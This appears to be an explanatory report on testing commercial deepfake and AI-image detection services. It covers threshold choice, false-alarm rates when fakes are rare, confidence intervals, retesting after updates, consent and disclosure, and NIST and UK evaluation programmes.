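In RAID, compressing the altered pictures weakened the perturbation against some detectors and hardly at all against others. Shrinking or cropping them weakened it much more, but also discarded most of the picture. A social media platform that compresses and shrinks uploads may therefore weaken some attacks unintentionally. The researchers did not try to protect their perturbations against such processing, and they expect that a determined opponent would. They report the change in AUC, which doesn't show how many more genuine pictures a service would flag.

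Lowering the threshold has a cost that one can calculate, at least for re-edited fakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 uploads are re-edited deepfakes, and a customer sends them all to Hive's AI-image detector. With the rates that Kim and colleagues measured, the result would be:

| Threshold | Fakes caught | Genuine pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 to 51 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Looser | 63 to 94 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 |

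At the looser threshold, more than nine in ten flagged pictures would be genuine. That would be acceptable for a fact-checking desk that looks at 50 suspicious pictures a day, but not for a platform that removes flagged pictures automatically.

Alecci and colleagues recommend combining different signals, retesting regularly with realistic changes and sending uncertain cases to further automated checks or to people. They didn't test such a system. Combining Hive's two services makes sense, since one caught most of the original deepfakes and the other caught many of the re-edited ones. But a customer who flags a picture whenever either service does also gets the false alarms of both. If each wrongly flags 10% of genuine pictures, together they will wrongly flag between 10% and 20%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same pictures. Of 9,900 genuine uploads, people would have to check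 between 990 and 1,980.

The companies that run image generators could also screen the pictures users upload for editing, restrict the edits or mark the output visibly. Kim and colleagues discuss these measures without testing them. Screening would need a reliable deepfake detector, and every false alarm would stop someone from editing their own photo. Restrictions would burden the many people with harmless requests, and a visible mark would discourage some of them from using the tool.

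## How to test a cloud service on synthetic media

A company that wants to rent one of these services has to run its own test, because every published error rate was measured on particular pictures, at a particular threshold and on a particular date. Suppose a dating site receives 10,000 profile pictures a day and wants to find the ones that a generative model made or altered.

### Decide what a flag will do

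The site should first write down what happens to a flagged picture, because the same service can be accurate enough to pick pictures for staff to review but far too inaccurate to close accounts automatically. A false alarm takes a member of staff a minute or two to check, but if software closes the account, the site loses an honest member.

Gazis and colleagues attribute many detector failures in practice to people treating deepfake detection as one uniform problem. Similarly, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes in its guidance on synthetic content that catching 80% of fakes at a 1% false alarm rate may or may not be good enough, depending on how the result is used in decisions and how much is at stake.

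Before anyone labels a picture, the site also has to decide what counts as a fake, including whether a selfie with a skin-smoothing filter does. Chandra et al. and Lin et al. defined fakes differently, which is one reason their results can't be compared. If staff will see the service's score and then decide for themselves, the site should test the staff too. NIST suggests measuring how accurately and quickly people judge with and without the software.

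### Collect pictures of known origin

NIST advises testers to use genuine and fake pictures that resemble those the service will process in practice. The features it lists for matching include subject matter, cultural context such as clothing, file size, ordinary damage such as compression, and deliberate attacks. For the dating site, that means phone selfies taken in bars and bathrooms rather than the polished portraits in many research collections.

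Every item also needs a label that the tester can defend. For genuine pictures, the site can ask staff and volunteers for the original files from their cameras. For fakes, it can make its own and note the tool and version. Fakes collected from the internet are more realistic, but their origin may be unknown. The VendorBench researchers kept a register of the 21 sources behind their fakes. They fully verified 15, partly verified four, and deliberately kept two of unknown origin because a real service receives such pictures too. The site could do the same if it reports the results for home-made and collected fakes separately.

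The test set doesn't need the same share of fakes as the site's uploads. If 1% of uploads are fake, a realistic sample with 300 fakes would need 30,000 pictures. A tester can use far fewer by measuring the miss rate on 300 fakes and the false alarm rate on a few thousand genuine pictures, then combining the two rates using the share of fakes the site expects.

### Keep the newest generators apart

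A test should score fakes from the most recent generators separately. Detectors usually do best on generators whose output they trained on, and an average over old and new fakes hides the difference.

Detectors can miss many more face morphs when the software that made them is unfamiliar. A morph blends photos of two people into one portrait, so that both can pass as the person in a passport. In August 2025, NIST reported that the best detectors that judge a single photo catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they have trained on morphs from the same software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall to well below 40%. A test set with equal numbers of both would give a combined rate of about 70%, which is far from the rate for either group.

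A customer rarely knows what a vendor trained on, but release dates can rule out some generators. A detector released in March can't have been trained on output from a generator released in June, unless the vendor had early access.

### Process the pictures as the site does

If the site shrinks and recompresses every upload before it calls the service, the test pictures should go through the same code. Genuine pictures need this treatment as much as fakes do, a step that Pirogov and Artemev left out.

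Processing can also shift the scores. Miyachi and Uys found that their detector's scores were reasonably close to true probabilities on clean files, but much less so after heavy manipulation and recompression. A threshold that the site picks on clean files may therefore be wrong for the files it sends. The clean originals are still worth sending once, because the gap between the two results shows how much accuracy the site loses through its own processing. If the test uses four versions of each of 300 fakes, the sample size is still 300.

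### Record every answer in full

In its 2025 pilot test of detectors for AI-generated images, NIST (2025) required each team to submit a model version and a raw confidence score for every image, and to put its chosen threshold in the file name. A customer testing a cloud service should also log the date and time, the request settings and the complete response.

Saving the complete response matters because testers can misread a score. Neural Defend, which came first in *VendorBench-100*, runs several checks on a picture, each of which returns a label and the confidence in that label. A confidence of 0.9 beside "genuine" means a score of about 0.1 for "fake". A tester who logged only the 0.9 would have the result backwards and couldn't correct it later. The VendorBench researchers converted such scores for all five services but checked the conversions against only a sample of the raw responses.

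The log should also include response time. Neural Defend averaged 175 milliseconds per image and Reality Defender averaged 21.9 seconds. A 22-second delay is too long for a member uploading a profile picture but acceptable in a review queue.

Testers should decide how to count refusals and errors before the test starts, and the best rule is to match what the site's software will do with them. If the software publishes pictures that the service refuses to judge, a refused fake counts as a miss. If it sends refusals to staff, they count toward the staff's workload.

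### Set the threshold on one part and report on another

A tester who sets the threshold and measures the errors on the same pictures will tend to underestimate the error rate. Suppose the site takes 100 genuine pictures and sets the threshold just above their highest score. That choice guarantees a false alarm rate of zero on those pictures. But if the next genuine picture comes from the same mix, it is as likely as any other to have the highest score of all 101, so the chance that it sets off an alarm is 1 in 101, or about 1%.

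The site should therefore split its collection at random, choose the threshold on one part and publish only the results from the other. Pictures of the same person, or frames from the same video, have to stay in the same part, because otherwise the second part would contain near copies of the pictures used to choose the threshold.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) describes a passport office that sets its morph detector's threshold strictly enough for its investigators to handle the daily number of false alarms. The dating site can choose its threshold the same way. If its staff can check 100 wrongly flagged pictures a day out of about 9,900 genuine ones, it can accept a false alarm rate of 1%. With 2,000 genuine pictures in the first part, the right threshold is the score that 20 of them exceed.

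Ngan and Grother would set the threshold lower where fraud is more likely and a second check is available, such as when an applicant enrols from home and can be asked to come to an office. More honest applicants would then have to make the trip, so this works only if they can get to the office.

### When fakes are rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of the site's 10,000 daily pictures are fake, and the service catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine pictures. It then flags 90 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine pictures, so 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

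The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (share of fakes × catch rate) ÷ (share of fakes × catch rate + share of genuine items × false alarm rate)

Catching more fakes would barely help. If the service caught all 100, the share of right alarms would rise only to 17%. Reducing false alarms makes a much bigger difference, as the next table shows for a service that still catches 90 of the 100 fakes:

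| False alarm rate | Genuine pictures flagged per day | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 48% |
| 0.3% | 30 | 75% |

NIST planned to compare detectors at a 10% false-alarm rate in its 2025 image pilot, and it compares morph detectors at 0.3%. A service could do well at 10% and still give the dating site's staff more false alarms than they can handle.

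The figures in the table's lower rows are optimistic, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer fakes. BitMind's detector caught 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 at a 1% false alarm rate. At those rates, 24 of the site's 123 alarms (20%) would be right.

All of this depends on the 1%, which the site doesn't know. It can estimate the share of fakes from the share of pictures flagged:

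share of fakes = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If a service detects 90% of fakes and has a 5% false alarm rate, and it raises 585 alarms in 10,000 pictures, the estimated share of fakes is (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%. This estimate is fragile, because if the true false alarm rate were 5.85%, the same 585 alarms would be consistent with no fakes at all. Having staff check a random sample of the alarms is safer.

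### How much a small test can show

In VendorBench, Reality Defender passed 19 of 21 genuine images, or 90.5%. Another 21 images would probably have given a different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook shortcut, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 78% to 103% here, and no service can pass 103% of pictures. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of items and z = 1.96:

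centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 19 of 21, the interval is centred on 84.2% with a half-width of 13.1 points, so it runs from about 71% to 97%. That means a false alarm rate anywhere from 3% to 29%. On the dating site's 9,900 genuine pictures, the service might wrongly flag anywhere from 260 to 2,900 a day, and the test can't narrow that range.

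More pictures narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Genuine images passed | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 21 | 90.5% | 71–97% |
| 190 of 210 | 90.5% | 86–94% |
| 1,900 of 2,100 | 90.5% | 89–92% |

A perfect score needs the same caution. If a service misses none of 300 fakes, the result shows only that its true miss rate is probably below about 1%, because a service with a 1% miss rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching them all. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate after zero errors in n independent trials is roughly 3 ÷ n. According to NIST, some researchers want detectors that flag no more than 0.01% of human-made content. To support such a claim, a tester would need about 30,000 genuine items with no false alarms.

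The limit assumes that the fakes are independent. If the 300 fakes are ten frames from each of 30 videos, and the service treats all the frames of a video alike, the test effectively contains 30 fakes, and the limit is about 10%.

### Repeat the test after every update

The site should send the same pictures again, along with fakes from newer generators, when the provider announces a new version, or every few months if it announces nothing. Repeating the old pictures shows whether the service has changed, and adding new fakes tests whether it has kept up with newer generators.

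Sending the same pictures to both versions of a service makes small differences easier to judge, because the tester can look at the pictures whose verdict changed. Suppose the old version missed 30 of 300 fakes and the new one misses 24, catching ten that the old one missed but missing four that the old one caught. Only 14 verdicts changed. If the two versions were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would happen about 18% of the time, so the site shouldn't renew a contract on that evidence alone.

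### What a black-box test cannot establish

A black-box test doesn't reveal the cause of an error. If a service misses more fakes after the images are shrunk, shrinking may have removed the traces its model relies on, or a step before the model may have resized the file again. Pairs of requests that differ in only one respect, like those Li and colleagues sent to liveness checks, can show which feature of the picture affects the verdict, but not why.

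A customer also can't tell whether the vendor trained on the test pictures. BitMind could check some of the public test sets for overlap with its training data because it holds that data. The safest course for an outsider is to use new pictures that have never been online, and to be suspicious of a service that does far better on a well-known public collection than on similar private pictures. Uploading private pictures gives the vendor a copy, and unless the contract forbids the vendor to keep them, a good result in the next round may mean only that the vendor has trained on them.

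A provider can also change its service during a test without telling anyone. To check for this, the tester can send 50 control pictures at the start, every day and at the end, sending each one twice within a minute. If the two answers differ, the service is inconsistent, as Tariq and colleagues found with chatbots. If they agree but drift from day to day, the service has probably changed. Steady answers are weaker evidence that it hasn't, because an update might affect only kinds of picture that aren't among the 50. The tester should also mix genuine pictures and fakes in random order. If all the genuine ones went out on Monday and all the fakes on Tuesday, an update on Monday night could make the service seem able to tell them apart.

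### Permission, consent and disclosure

A provider's terms of service can limit the number of requests, forbid attempts to bypass its security or restrict what customers publish. Google has already turned down the researchers who wanted to test its celebrity feature, and vendors' contracts required Chandra and colleagues to hide which company got which score. A buyer should ask for the right to test the service and show the results to an auditor before it signs, while it can still go to a competitor.

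Testing a live system takes more care than testing a programming interface, because a fake that gets through could open a real account. Li and colleagues attacked only accounts that volunteers had registered for the study.

Faces are personal data. Gazis and colleagues list the EU's General Data Protection Regulation among the laws that apply to deepfakes, because it covers biometric data and requires a lawful basis for using it. Consent is the clearest basis, and it should explicitly mention deepfakes. Someone who posted a portrait online hasn't agreed to let a stranger put their face on another body and upload the result to a cloud provider.

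Testers can avoid manipulating images of real people by using AI-generated faces. According to NIST's *GenAI* page on its 2026 deepfake project, the agency is building a benchmark from such faces, altered with face swaps, body swaps and changes of context. NIST's research protection office has reviewed the project under the rules for research on human subjects. Using generated faces makes the results a little harder to interpret, because a detector that flags a face swap between two generated portraits may be reacting to the swap or to the portraits themselves. Testers also still need real photographs of real people for the genuine half of any test.

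The law bars most testers from using some kinds of fakes. NIST points out that laws against producing or possessing child sexual abuse material make it harder to test tools meant to catch it. In Britain, a ban on creating or requesting deepfake intimate images of adults without their consent was due to take effect on 6 February 2026. Under that ban, a company can't generate such images of strangers to test a filter.

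If the test uncovers a way to get past a service, the tester should tell the vendor before publishing it. Dong and colleagues did this with the forged watermarks, and Amazon released an update. An attacker can't learn a method from an ordinary error rate, so a vendor has little claim to delay its publication. In both cases the vendor will want examples. The tester should share some of the failures and withhold the rest, so that a later test can show whether the vendor fixed the weakness or only corrected the results for the shared pictures.

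### NIST's evaluations

NIST's GenAI programme sets teams that generate content against teams that try to detect it. In the 2025 image pilot, detection teams received the pictures and returned scores. NIST couldn't prevent them from tuning their systems on the test images, labelling the images by hand or using one image's content to judge another, so its rules forbade all three. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) limits the task to completely AI-generated pictures and excludes real ones that were only sharpened or resized with AI. A good score is therefore little evidence of how well a system detects face swaps in genuine photographs.

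The programme is of limited help to buyers. They can't use it to compare two vendors, because NIST's report on the pilot leaves out the teams' names and the rules forbid participants to advertise their rank. These restrictions keep NIST from appearing to endorse a product.

NIST lists a text challenge and an image watermark challenge as ongoing, both with a launch date of October 2026, and new image and audio challenges as upcoming. It has yet to publish the evaluation plan for the watermark challenge. Its page on the deepfake benchmark gives no results. NIST justifies that project by saying that detection systems lose 45–50% of their performance between academic tests and real use. The figure matches what Chandra and colleagues measured for free detectors, so it doesn't describe commercial services.

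The programme on face morphing is older and more useful to a buyer. Ngan and Grother report that NIST has published results since 2019 on pictures that it keeps secret from developers, who submit their software to NIST for testing. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, whose accuracy results date from 9 January 2026, names each algorithm's developer and gives the share of morphs the algorithm misses when it wrongly flags 0.3% of genuine photos. A newer part of the evaluation tests whether software can recover the original faces from a morph.

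NIST keeps adding morphs as techniques change, including two made with diffusion models. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a talk by Mei Ngan about a leading detector that caught about 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine photos. The detector compares the suspect photo with a second one known to be genuine. If one passport photo in 1,000 were a morph (a guess, since nobody knows the real share), the detector would find about seven of the ten morphs among 10,000 photos and wrongly flag about 100 others. At those rates, it makes sense for agencies to run such detectors behind the scenes and investigate flagged cases afterwards, as Ngan suggests, rather than turn people away because of an alarm.

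### The UK's framework

On 5 February 2026, the British government announced a framework for evaluating deepfake detection. In *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, it promised to test leading detection technologies against sexual abuse, fraud and impersonation, and then to use the framework to set expectations for industry. Two weeks later, its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* listed the Home Office, the tax authority and the Alan Turing Institute among the bodies involved. The results were still to come, and neither announcement gives an error rate, a list of products or a rule for choosing test items.

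The government also funded a Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Microsoft hosted over four days in January 2026. More than 350 people took part, in teams that sorted real, fake and partly manipulated recordings in scenarios such as election security and forged documents. The Home Office had shown the results of an earlier challenge to over 200 officials in London in July 2024, according to a post on a government innovation blog, ACE's *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024). CREST's *UK Home Office Deepfake Detection Challenge* mentions benchmark tests alongside the live event. The benchmark tests are the part that could help a buyer, because a team's success under time pressure depends on its people as much as its tools.

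### Public benchmarks and their rules

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but vendors can also train on it. The VendorBench researchers have released their 100 images and the results, so others can check the published scores. A high score from a service updated after July 2026 will be harder to interpret, because the vendor may have trained on the images. Vendors can't train on NIST's secret morphs, but outsiders have to trust NIST's labels and calculations. A buyer can run a public benchmark to check that its own test software produces scores close to the published ones, then base its decision on a private set.

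Competitions add another problem because teams optimise whatever the organisers measure. Researchers from Purdue University, the University at Buffalo, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions ran a competition for detectors that work equally well across gender and skin tone. AlphaGalileo's *Fairness or folly?* reports that the most successful teams prioritised the fairness measures in ways that exposed fundamental flaws in the evaluation protocol. In general, a detector could do well on a fairness measure by flagging nobody, since it would treat every group the same.

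The dating site can avoid this problem by reporting the miss rate and the false alarm rate for each group of members instead of a single fairness score. It will need enough genuine pictures from each group. With only 21 per group, a service could wrongly flag two women and five men, and the difference might be due to chance.
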